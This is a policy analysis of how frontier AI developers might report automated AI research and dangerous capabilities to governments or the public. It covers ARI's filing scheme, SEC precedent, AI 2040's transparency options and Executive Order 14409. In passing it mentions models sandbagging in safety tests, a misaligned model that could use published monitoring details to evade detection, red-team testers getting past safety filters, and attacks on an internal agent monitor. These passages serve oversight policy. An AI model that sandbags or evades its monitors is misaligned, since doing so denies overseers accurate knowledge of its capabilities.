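A duty that begins when a developer "first observes" an ability gives the developer a reason not to look for it. Toner and colleagues found that companies already often lack incentives to put significant resources into collecting information about automated research, even though doing so has no bad consequences for them. If a test result could lead to a public notice or an inspection, companies would have slightly less reason to run the test. Without hiding anything, a company could run fewer tests, stop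 short of getting the best performance out of a model, or assign too few staff to the index.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes three triggers for reports from technical teams in her government project. Teams would report at regular intervals, such as every quarter, each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a list of abilities. The first two triggers do not depend on test results, so a team could not postpone those reports by postponing a test. She notes that developers already had compute triggers for their own evaluations, at every twofold increase for OpenAI, fourfold for Anthropic and sixfold for Google DeepMind.

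Compute counts work less well for automated research, because a company can automate more of its work by using an existing model more heavily. A duty attached to a single model is also weak, because research can easily move to another model. After OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, its use of computing power for Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2 percent in a week, but work on other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. OpenAI reported this openly, and there was nothing improper about it. A measure of automation should therefore cover the whole company.

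The rule could also require a report whenever a developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability. OpenAI used this standard in its August 7 announcement, which said only that the company could not rule out Critical abilities. A company that had not run the tests would have to report, because it could not rule anything out. Companies would therefore need to test to avoid reporting. The standard would produce more false alarms, but it is the only one of these fixes that gives companies a reason to find out what their models can do.

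Models may make testing unreliable by performing differently in safety tests than in real conditions, which OpenAI's framework calls sandbagging. Under the framework, staff should either find a way around the problem or assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. A reporting rule could use that upper bound to decide whether a report is required.

### Reporting below the danger line

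Hastings-Woodhouse recommends setting the threshold for reporting an ability well below the point at which the risk becomes unacceptable. As long as the science of evaluation is immature, she would set the reporting thresholds very conservatively.

The best argument for a buffer is that crossing the highest thresholds has the most serious consequences for a company. Under OpenAI's framework, if a model reaches Critical in self-improvement, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. If that finding also triggered the only report, outsiders would hear nothing until the company was ready to accept a halt, and its leaders would have a strong incentive to doubt the evidence. Companies would find it much easier to admit crossing a lower threshold that required only a report. Thresholds for slowing research could then be set higher.

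METR's review supports a buffer for a different reason. METR criticised Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated. A trigger set at full automation could miss a period when research was already two or three times as fast.

The objection to an early trigger is that it may require reports too early for them to be meaningful, as the AI Futures Project member's reply to Ball implies. Officials would also start to ignore the reports if they received too many. Toner and colleagues add that a mandate might discourage the informal exchanges with government that some workshop participants valued.

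Several thresholds would address most of this better than one. A company could report when AI led 10, 25 and 50 percent of its research, and again if it could no longer rule out a doubling of its research speed. On Anthropic's figures, the first report would have come in the spring or early summer of 2026 and the second in August, when no halt was being considered. Officials could have used the time between the two reports to estimate how fast AI's share was growing, which they could not have done from either report alone. Anthropic's index rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, so even a threshold set well below the level of concern might give only a few months' warning.

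## What should a report contain, and how soon is it due?

The notice that Kokotajlo and Ball proposed in 2024 would say only that a model has a major new capability, and it had no deadline. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that developers report every quarter on how much of their AI research they have automated, and within four business days if that changes significantly. ARI borrowed this schedule from the reports that US public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). One of those reports covers cyberattacks, and there are now more than two years of filings to learn from.

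### ARI's filing scheme

The scheme would cover any developer that has trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Unlike California's strictest duties, it would have no revenue test, so a company that sold nothing and kept its best model for research would still have to file. Better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a capable model needs, so the regulator would review the 10²⁶ threshold regularly and eventually switch to a definition based on what models can do.

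The blueprint names five areas of risk: weapons such as chemical and biological ones, hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and automated AI research. For each, a developer's safety framework would have to specify when the company notifies federal authorities. Only automated research would also require quarterly filings. ARI argues that faster research could bring on all the other dangers before the government could update its safety standards. People also review less of the work as AI takes over more of it, so ARI wants reporting in place early. Nobody knows whether automated research will accelerate sharply or stall, and the companies that hold the evidence that could settle the question have reasons to keep it private.

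The main figures in a quarterly filing would be ones an auditor could check, such as the share of computing power a company gives to autonomous AI work. Companies would report this share for each of four broad categories, one of which is safety, evaluation and oversight. Congress would set the categories, and the regulator would write the measurement rules. Companies could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI's work is worth, but only as a supplement.

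There is good reason for a report to begin with figures that a regulator can check. In a November update, OpenAI reported asking its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. That is close to the half that Clymer and colleagues use to define an automated company, but a regulator could not verify the researchers' answers, and computing logs are easier to audit.

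The compute measure depends on what counts as autonomous work. Suppose a company spends 5 percent of its computing power on running AI agents and 60 percent on experiments, half of which the agents designed and launched. Its autonomous share of computing is 5 percent if only running the agents counts and 35 percent if their experiments count too. The regulator would have to choose a definition before the first filing, or two companies doing the same thing could report very different numbers.

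Each filing would also describe how well people were overseeing the automated work. ARI would judge whether the oversight was meaningful by asking whether:

- people can step in, and do, before the AI's output goes into the company's wider research;
- the volume and speed of the output still let a supervisor properly assess each separate action;
- the supervisor has enough information and resources to check that the system is safe;
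- review procedures leave people in real control of decisions that the AI makes by itself.

Companies would support this with numbers, such as the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined. The condition on volume may already be hard to meet. In August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. If a person needed two hours to check a day of an agent's work, reviewing everything would take more than six hours of each researcher's eight-hour day. Companies will therefore check samples. The sampling rate may be the most useful number in the scheme, because if it fell quarter after quarter, officials would know that people were losing track of the work even though nothing had gone wrong.

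A developer that discovered a material shift in automation between quarterly filings would have four business days to report it. The report would include auditable measures of the gain and list any steps the shift had triggered under the developer's safety framework. Most filings would be confidential. Developers would also keep internal records for the regulator to inspect. They would face penalties for knowingly false statements or missing records, but not for a truthful disclosure alone or for an error they corrected in good faith.

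In the group's announcement, *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance*, by Rocco, ARI's president, Brad Carson, defends the plan by comparing AI companies with carmakers, banks and drug companies, which already have clear federal rules. When DiMolfetta covered the framework on October 26, Jay Clayton's task force was working out its own dealings with developers. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that the task force had begun work on "early warnings and systemized notifications" from the companies about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and other issues. ARI's filings would also regularly cover research in which nothing had gone wrong.

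### What a one-fact notice leaves out

A notice containing one fact suits an ability that a model either has or lacks, but it suits research speed badly, because the evidence there comes as a range. METR spent months inside Anthropic in 2026 estimating how much AI was accelerating the company's research. According to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its main finding was that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own framework. With a range that wide, careful people could disagree about whether to file a notice, but a report that gave the estimate and its range would be useful either way.

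The more a report must contain, the more a company may want to withhold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of not helping other developers. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions and disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material. A disclosure law should require similar transparency about omissions. A company could leave out a method, but it would have to state what kind of information was missing and whether the conclusion depended on it.

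Even the full evidence might not have settled much, because both METR and Anthropic researchers were very unsure how to interpret it. Officials who received a long filing would need staff able to challenge its claims.

AI companies already publish some of what ARI wants reported. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. OpenAI's November update breaks down success by type of task. Its agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent of those that involved launching them, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code for running finished models. A single average would hide how much better the agents are at monitoring than at the other two, which supports ARI's use of separate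 categories. Filing would probably add only a modest burden for companies that already collect such figures.

A company could build a far better hacking model with people doing nearly all the research, and the automation figures in its regular filings under ARI's plan would hardly change. The one-fact notice would alert officials to that model. ARI's plan would still require the company to notify officials when the model reached the notification point in its framework, and government examiners would test the company's models themselves. But the examiners would work mainly to a schedule, and each company would write its own notification point, subject to federal minimum standards. A good rule therefore needs a short notice when a model crosses a threshold as well as regular figures on the research.

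### The SEC's rule on cyberattacks

US public companies use Form 8-K to announce major events between their quarterly reports. Some events, such as a bankruptcy, must always be reported. Since December 2023, Item 1.05 of the form has also required companies to report cyber incidents, but only if they are material, meaning there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider them important. According to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*, a company must describe the nature, scope, timing and likely impact of an incident within four business days of determining that it is material. Loeb & Loeb's *SEC Director of Corporate Finance Issues Guidance on Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents* mentions a provision for delay, which applies when the US Attorney General finds that prompt disclosure would endanger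 national security or public safety. An AI rule that required public notices would probably need a similar provision.

Few companies have filed under Item 1.05. In the May 2026 update of its tracker, the law firm Debevoise counted 29 in the rule's first 29 months, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026). Another 50 had reported incidents voluntarily under Item 8.01, a catch-all with no deadline. Most of those voluntary reports never led to a finding that the incident was material.

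SEC guidance encouraged this split. In May 2024, the agency's staff clarified that Item 1.05 was only for mandatory reports, and companies then appeared to move other incidents to Item 8.01, which is voluntary, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025). Of 41 companies that disclosed incidents since April 2024, 26 used Item 8.01. The change made mandatory filings more meaningful, but it also shows that companies will use a less strict category when one is available.

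Companies' cybersecurity reports to the SEC have drawn more complaints about vagueness than lateness. Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) found that companies reported incidents quickly but gave little more than the minimum detail, and that they filed far fewer reports than the growing threat would suggest. Greenberg Traurig found that newer filings, especially the mandatory ones, gave more information about the systems and data affected, so companies may have been improving with practice.

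The record on speed is limited evidence of how quickly companies disclose incidents, because the four-day deadline starts only when a company decides that an incident is material. The SEC expects companies to assess incidents promptly but doesn't say how many days that may take. A company that spent three weeks deciding and one day filing would meet the deadline. Outsiders also can't tell how long companies took to decide when they judged their incidents not material and said nothing.

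The rule was still operating in the summer of 2026. SEC API's *Cybersecurity Incidents* describes an Item 1.05 report that River Financial Corp filed on June 25 and then amended three times. Enforcement has been light. Vaquill AI (2026) counts four settlements, all from October 2024 and totaling about $7 million, and the SEC's best-known case, against the software company SolarWinds, was dismissed in November 2025. Lawyers still expected the agency to scrutinise cyber disclosures under its chairman, Paul Atkins, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins' SEC* (2026). Political support for the quarterly half of ARI's model is less certain, because the Trump administration has pushed to move companies away from quarterly reporting.

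Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, note that push and propose a closer copy of the cyber rule, with a Form 8-K item for AI incidents. They would focus on material impacts instead of "abstract capabilities". That makes sense for investors, but it would miss most of what supporters of capability disclosure want to know. The SEC's May 2024 statement told companies to weigh harm to their reputation, customer relationships and competitiveness, as well as the risk of lawsuits, according to Debevoise (2025). All of these are harms to the company. A model that could do AI research might be good for shareholders and still be something the government urgently needed to know about. ARI avoids this problem by borrowing the SEC's deadline but not its test. Under ARI's scheme, the change in automation itself has to be material, whatever its effect on the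 share price.

### When the clock starts

In the main text of ARI's blueprint, the deadline runs from when a company discovers a material shift, but in the summary table it runs from the shift itself. Discovery is the more workable starting point, since a company cannot report what it has not noticed. It is also stricter than the SEC's rule, which lets the company finish deliberating before the deadline starts.

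For GPT-6 Astra, a report due within four business days could have fallen before or after release, depending on when the clock started. OpenAI said on Friday, August 7, that it could not rule out a Critical cybersecurity rating for the model. A report counted from that day would have been due on August 13, three weeks before Astra began reaching customers on September 3. OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1, and a report counted from then would have been due on September 8 because of Labor Day. OpenAI made both statements voluntarily, but under the later deadline a less willing company could have released the model first and still reported on time.

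A discovery trigger still requires the company to judge whether a shift is material, which is especially hard when change is gradual. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude led grew by about one percentage point a week between February and August 2026. A one-point change would hardly seem material, so a company could truthfully say in any given week that it had not discovered a material shift. Fixed thresholds for that share, such as 10 and 25 percent, would solve this by leaving little to argue about, as with the 8-K item for bankruptcy.

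Moran's bill also counts its seven-day deadline from discovery, and to make that deadline realistic, it lets developers file an initial report in good faith and supplement it as they learn more, according to Gladewater Mirror. A company that expects to correct its first report has less reason to wait until it is certain.

### What a delay costs

How much a model improves during a delay depends on how fast AI is improving, which is usually measured by METR's time horizon. The AI Futures Project estimated that this horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January, estimated a shorter doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. If the horizon doubles every *T* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*) in *t* days.

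| Delay | Growth if doubling takes four months | Growth if doubling takes 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 6 days (four business days and a weekend) | 1.03 times | 1.05 times |
| 7 days (the deadline in Moran's bill) | 1.04 times | 1.06 times |
| 25 days (from OpenAI's first warning about Astra's rating to its confirmation) | 1.15 times | 1.21 times |
| 91 days (between quarterly filings) | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
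| 131 days (a quarter plus 40 days to prepare the filing) | 2.1 times | 2.8 times |

The last row matters because public companies don't file on the day a quarter ends. Larger companies have 40 days, and ARI would let the regulator set the equivalent deadline for AI developers. If developers also had 40 days, officials could learn of a change more than four months after it happened, by which time the best models might handle tasks twice as long.

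The start date of the filing period matters far more than whether the period lasts four business days or seven days, a difference of about half a percent of growth. Waiting for OpenAI to be sure about Astra would have allowed several times as much growth as the whole six-day filing period.

The four-day filing is for situations where research speeds up as it does in *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain's progress multiplier rises from 4 to 50 in six months. Quarterly filings would record that trend correctly, but each would be badly out of date by the time officials read it.

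Progress in real work may be slower than the table implies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He found that from June to October, the length of research task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend predicted. By OpenAI's figures, its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. At a steady pace, that is about ten percentage points a quarter and well under one point in six days. A quarterly filing would therefore lose some, but not most, of its value by arriving late.

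The use of AI is growing faster than its success rate. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of agent computing a day at public prices, 62 percent more than in September. At that rate, usage would more than quadruple in a quarter. One month is a weak basis for a trend, and ARI's measure is a share of computing power rather than a dollar amount. Still, such figures could change a lot between filings, so a rule that treated every jump in agent use as material might require a report every month.

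### Repeated tests and premature reports

Starting the reporting period earlier makes it more likely that a company will report an ability that its model doesn't have. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and may test many of them. Suppose a test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly showing that a checkpoint has crossed a threshold. If the company tests ten checkpoints that are all below the threshold, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 percent. Real errors would be less independent, because checkpoints from the same training run are similar, but the risk would still grow with every test.

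A company can reduce false alarms by repeating a positive test before filing. If both tests have to be positive, the chance of a false alarm across the ten checkpoints falls to about 2.5 percent, but the company is more likely to miss a real ability. A test that detects the ability 80 percent of the time would detect it twice in a row only 64 percent of the time, so the company would more often have to wait for the next checkpoint. Repeating the test seems worthwhile if checkpoints are days apart, but not if they are months apart.

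Repeated testing also lets a company avoid reporting if one negative result can cancel an earlier positive one, because the company can keep testing until it gets a negative. With the same test, which detects the ability 80 percent of the time, a model that has the ability would produce at least one negative result in five tries about two-thirds of the time. The rule should therefore require the company to choose the number of repeats in advance and report every result.

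A checkpoint is not always a good guide to the finished model, because later training can add abilities or teach the model to refuse to use them. The o3 model that OpenAI's customers received in 2025, for example, was different from the one that had produced its famous test score. A report should state which version the company tested, what stage of training it had reached, and whether anyone inside the company was already using it. Officials would treat a half-trained model that nobody was using differently from one that was already writing the company's code.

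Some premature reports would do little harm if companies labelled them as unconfirmed. Most of the voluntary cyber reports came to nothing, and River Financial's three amendments were an ordinary use of the system. But the SEC's experience suggests that companies would overuse an unconfirmed category and leave their reports there if they could. A developer that filed an unconfirmed report should have to confirm or withdraw it by a fixed date, perhaps 30 days later, and explain which tests led to its decision.

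## Should the public be told, or only the government?

The proposals so far would send the same kind of report to different readers. Kokotajlo and Ball would make their proposed notice public. ARI would keep most of the quarterly filings it proposes confidential between the developer and a regulator. Moran's bill would send reports to the Commerce Department, which would pass the most serious ones to a few leaders in Congress. All would inform someone outside the company of what its best model can do, but they differ on whether the benefits of a wider audience are worth the risks.

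### The case for telling the public

An official who receives a confidential report needs help to interpret it. In its AI 2040 plan, published in July 2026, the AI Futures Project points out that the only technical experts with the latest information work for the companies the official is trying to regulate. Secrecy rules would stop the official from showing the report to anyone else. Company staff may advise honestly, but they have a large financial interest in the outcome. If the report is public, academics and rival developers can point out its mistakes, and officials can use their criticism.

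METR's recent work gives some idea of the value of wider criticism. For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta about the danger of losing control of their models. A staff member who ran the process later wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that METR had to justify each question in advance by showing how it related to misalignment. METR could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people can't read, and all four companies said that theirs did not. It couldn't simply ask how they trained their models, although the answers might have revealed problems that nobody had thought of. A friend of the staff member compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of a door that might be unlocked.

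For months, only a small group inside METR could see and discuss all the answers. Many new considerations came up once the companies had finished removing sensitive material and METR could talk to more people. This is one person's account, and the author plainly favours openness, but it is a rare first-hand description of what a wider group noticed after a small one had studied the evidence.

Legislators need the information too. Under Moran's bill, most of Congress would vote on AI laws without knowing what the developers already had.

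A government-only rule also relies on the government not being part of the danger. The AI Futures Project worries that officials could quietly order a company to train its models to serve them, for instance by spreading propaganda or helping with surveillance. The officials who read the confidential reports might then have the most reason to keep them secret. Secrecy can also hide unfair treatment of a company. If a developer complains that a regulator is punishing it for political reasons, and the regulator replies that the developer's model is dangerous, courts and voters can't judge between them without seeing the evidence.

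### The case for telling only the government

Some details would help attackers if published, but companies can still share them with government officials. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) warns that if a company describes how it monitors its models, or how it tests that monitoring, hackers could learn where the weak points are. A misaligned model could use the same information to avoid detection.

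Rivals would also read public reports. If a company disclosed that it had begun a large new training run, or had moved much of its computing power from customers to internal research, rivals would learn about its strategy months early. Charnock and colleagues add that a rival might respond by speeding up its own internal research.

Companies may also be more willing to reveal a weakness to someone who will not publicise it, and Charnock and colleagues cite research suggesting that private reviews are more open and collaborative. Publicity could give companies another reason not to look for problems. METR has warned of this risk, and the AI Futures Project concedes that its own plan carries it.

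Private arrangements have improved safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI gave American and British government testers unpublished versions of the filters that block dangerous requests. The testers found ways around them, and the companies used those findings to strengthen the filters. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic would have been much less likely to give the public that kind of access.

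These are good reasons to keep methods and weaknesses private. They are weaker reasons to hide the fact that a model has reached a milestone, because that fact would not show an attacker how to get past a model's safeguards. Confidential reports to the government can also be stolen, and a longer report would give a thief more. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, notes that concentrating sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

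### AI 2040 and nearly total openness

The AI Futures Project now wants far more openness than the notice Kokotajlo and Ball proposed in 2024, which would have disclosed only one fact. Its AI 2040 plan recommends Plan A, a deal in which the United States and China regulate frontier AI together, so that neither has to cut corners for fear of the other. Any transparency arrangement under the deal would have to let each government verify how the other uses its computing power and keep model weights secure even against state hackers. It would also have to preserve the public's access to frontier models, because people learn more from using a model than from reading its test results.

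The group describes four options, though the shutdown belongs to a separate plan in which large-scale AI research stops.

| Option | Who could see the research | New models | Public debate about whether a model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everyone, almost immediately | Allowed | Very well informed |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and American and Chinese auditors inside a secure site; others get reports with parts removed | Allowed | Depends on what the auditors may publish |
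| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site or send information out | Allowed | Uninformed |
| Shutdown | Nobody, because computing-intensive AI research is banned | Banned | No new models to debate |

The group prefers total research transparency. Companies would train models and run experiments in special data centres that both governments monitored. Nobody, including the companies' own researchers, could view a model's weights directly. Code, experimental results and the AI systems' written reasoning would go into a database, and anyone could request material from it. Members of the public could also pay for computing time in the centres and run experiments on unfinished models, just as company researchers do.

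The centres would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second, mainly to stop anyone smuggling out the weights. If a model's weights filled one terabyte, stealing them would take nearly 12 days, even if the thief had the whole connection. Anyone could inspect a copy of the outgoing data, so such a theft would be hard to hide, though a patient thief might disguise it. An auction would decide whose requests went out first. This would give rich companies more influence over what the public saw first, but everyone would receive the same material once it left.

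The authors weighed the risk that openness would help secret projects copy published methods against the risk that secrecy would lead to badly designed regulation. They think bad regulation is the greater danger, although they guess that about two-thirds of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, compared with a seventh under algorithmic security. They also doubt that anyone can keep algorithms secret from a determined state. Instead of relying on secrecy, they would limit how quickly companies develop new algorithms.

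Their most original argument for public disclosure is about incentives. Many researchers value being able to read a model's reasoning in English, but a company might gain an advantage from a model that reasons in a form people cannot read. If only government auditors could see the method, the company would have a reason to develop such a model and then persuade the auditors that it was safe. Public disclosure would let rivals copy the method immediately, so the company would lose the safety benefit of readable reasoning and gain almost nothing.

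AI 2040's argument for publishing all research depends on the deal with China. Under Plan A, a company that copied a rival's method would still face limits on how fast it could advance. If Congress made all American research public without such a deal, every competitor could use each new method to advance faster. AI 2040 therefore doesn't support publishing everything under an ordinary disclosure law. Its points about biased advice and abuse of power are much more relevant to such a law, because they apply to any government that receives reports in secret.

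The AI Futures Project expects leading AI companies and much of the executive branch to oppose total transparency. The METR employee finds total transparency very attractive but unlikely, since it would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and much of the United States' lead over China. The employee expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, which METR is trying to build.

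### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 is the nearest thing the United States has to a channel that informs only the government. According to the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it has four main parts:

1. Agencies develop a classified process for testing how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
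2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets that definition.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. Confidentiality and intellectual property terms apply.
4. The developer and the government together choose which partners get early access, so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

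All of this is voluntary, and the order says that it does not authorise licensing. It does not require a report to Congress or the public. The arrangement would also be a poor way for officials to learn about automated AI research, because the tests cover only hacking and the access period assumes a planned release.

#### What the White House withheld

The agencies finished the framework by their August 1 deadline, an official told CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) without giving details. On August 4 the White House briefed a small group of companies and told them it would not publish the document. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, leaving other developers, researchers and US allies without them. An article carried by the AI Now Institute names Anthropic,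 OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants.

It is unclear why the White House kept the framework private. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. Classifying a benchmark makes sense, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them. That reasoning doesn't apply to the rules for taking part. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why the framework was private (*White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*).

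Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported leaked details of the framework. It covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the review, companies would have to limit employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs. If this account is right, a developer not involved in the framework couldn't tell whether its next model would be covered.

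Days after Trump signed the order, his administration also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to De Mooy. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. If Congress wants CAISI to publish capability notices, as Kokotajlo and Ball suggested for its predecessor, the statute should require publication by a fixed deadline so that an administration could not quietly stop it.

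#### Critics and defenders

Supporters and critics of stricter AI regulation agreed that the White House should publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, called it "the rulebook" for protecting the public and argued that it could not work if only tech companies knew its contents (Fortune, 2026). Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, who feared too much regulation, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors, which he thought would be more arbitrary than Biden's approach. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the Congressional AI Caucus, had already criticised the order for what it still allowed companies to release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026).

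Twenty-eight organisations signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) on September 9. They ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but wanted it to publish the standards, requirements and procedures. They argued that if only the largest companies knew the framework, it would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and help the largest companies influence their regulator.

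Secrecy can also discourage companies from joining a voluntary framework. Some in the industry worried that companies that had not been briefed would not volunteer their models, because they didn't know what they would be agreeing to. More generally, Congress's researchers warned that major developers might decline to take part in a voluntary scheme.

Fewer people defended the secrecy. A columnist for Semafor conceded that secret approval of drugs or cars would not inspire confidence, but thought the government had little to hide yet, because nobody can certify a model as safe and most of the expertise is in private companies. He saw the framework mainly as a way to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private. This is a reasonable defence of keeping test results secret, but it does not explain why the government should hide the rules. If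 the rules contain little, publishing them would do little harm.

In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR defended the policy's voluntary framework as "a workable starting point" and noted that Trump had rejected a broader draft in May.

De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models before release and classify some technical details. For the rest, she draws on export control, where the government for decades published the encryption strength or computing performance at which its rules applied, while keeping its assessment methods secret. It could similarly publish the categories of hacking ability that trigger a review. She also wants each review to end in one of a fixed set of outcomes, with written reasons, and the developer to be free to release the model if the government misses its deadline.

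By September 10 the White House had still not released the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued earlier that month to enforce a public-records request for the framework and the legal authority behind it. An obvious time to publish it would be when Jay Clayton's task force issues its forthcoming recommendations.

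### Telling the public part of it

Charnock and colleagues try to decide item by item whether to tell the public or only the government. They cover any model that a developer uses for sensitive internal work, such as AI research, writing training data or testing other models, even if customers can use it too. A company may give a model much more freedom inside its own systems than any customer would, so a public release doesn't reveal everything that matters about it.

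| Information | Examples | Main reasons to withhold it | Suggested compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on research and coding tests | Exposes strategy; may make rivals speed up | Public summary, with the most sensitive computing figures only for regulators or auditors |
| Usage | Tasks given to models; how long they work without human direction | Exposes how the company works; may attract criticism | Public summary, with details of autonomy for trusted outsiders |
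| Safety measures | Monitoring, and attempts to defeat it | Helps hackers or a misaligned model | General training methods in public, specific safeguards in private |
| Governance | Banned uses; who has access; how staff report concerns | May embarrass the company and discourage self-criticism | Public summary, with access details and audits in private |

They would start with four items that they think would bring significant benefits with little burden on companies: which worrying behaviours a company monitors and how it would respond, how the abilities of its internal and public models differ, what safety measures it has, and what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. They suggest that the share of reviewed changes may belong in a private report, because a low figure could cause alarm. The item on differing abilities is close to a capability notice. Developers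 can publish this information, as Anthropic did when it published test results for its unreleased Mythos model.

Some facts are sensitive only for a short time. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers tell regulators immediately how a new internal model relates to existing ones, and tell the public after a short delay. A fixed delay is easier to enforce than case-by-case judgements about secrecy, but it would have to be short while AI progress is rapid.

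The framework's main weakness is that, until researchers better understand the risks, it lets companies decide what to publish and what to report privately, even though they have the most to gain from privacy. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify a report, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because a written record could later prove them wrong. That seems optimistic, because a false statement is a risk to the company only if someone eventually compares it with what happened inside.

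#### Statistics, anonymous notices and auditors

The government could publish totals instead of individual findings. De Mooy asks for yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, with an unclassified summary for Congress and prompt public notice of any restriction. The figures would show whether the reviews ever changed anything, which outsiders cannot check now, without revealing how a model breaks into a network. But yearly totals would tell the public little about a milestone that one company reached last week.

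Anonymity is hard to preserve in such a small industry. Suppose five developers are at the frontier and CAISI announces that one of them has a model that can do most of a researcher's work. Each rival can rule itself out, which leaves four candidates. Reporters will call all five, and if three deny it and two decline to comment, only two candidates remain. A developer with nothing to report has no reason to stay silent, and a rule requiring silence would raise free speech problems. CAISI could wait and combine several notices in a quarterly announcement, but the public would lose some of the early warning the notice was meant to provide.

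An anonymous notice would probably protect the company for only a few days. That may not matter much, because OpenAI put its own name to its August warning about Astra, so at least one developer was willing to accept the consequences of being named. Anonymity would be more useful for details such as failed safety tests, where the public needs to know that a problem exists more than which company has it.

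A trusted intermediary could read everything and publish its conclusions. METR already does a version of this, but only on terms that each company accepts. During its first attempt to break Anthropic's monitoring from the inside, only one METR employee could know the details, and for three weeks he had to avoid revealing them in meetings with his own manager. Such strict confidentiality protects the company but keeps colleagues from catching the reviewer's mistakes. An auditor would be in a stronger position with a legal right to access and several staff cleared to discuss the same evidence.

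### What the disagreement depends on

The case for telling only the government is strongest if officials act on what they learn. Events in the summer of 2026 suggest that they sometimes do, at least when a model can hack. De Mooy describes a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export control order, followed by a two-week period in which OpenAI could offer GPT-5.6 only to a restricted group. About 100 organisations had approved access, but the government published no criteria for choosing them. Both interventions were substantial, but it isn't clear whether a private warning led to either, and both concerned models that the companies were selling or preparing to sell. There is no comparable evidence of how officials would respond to a private report that a company had automated its own research. In *AI 2027*, the officials who know about Agent-2 tighten security and leave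 the research alone.

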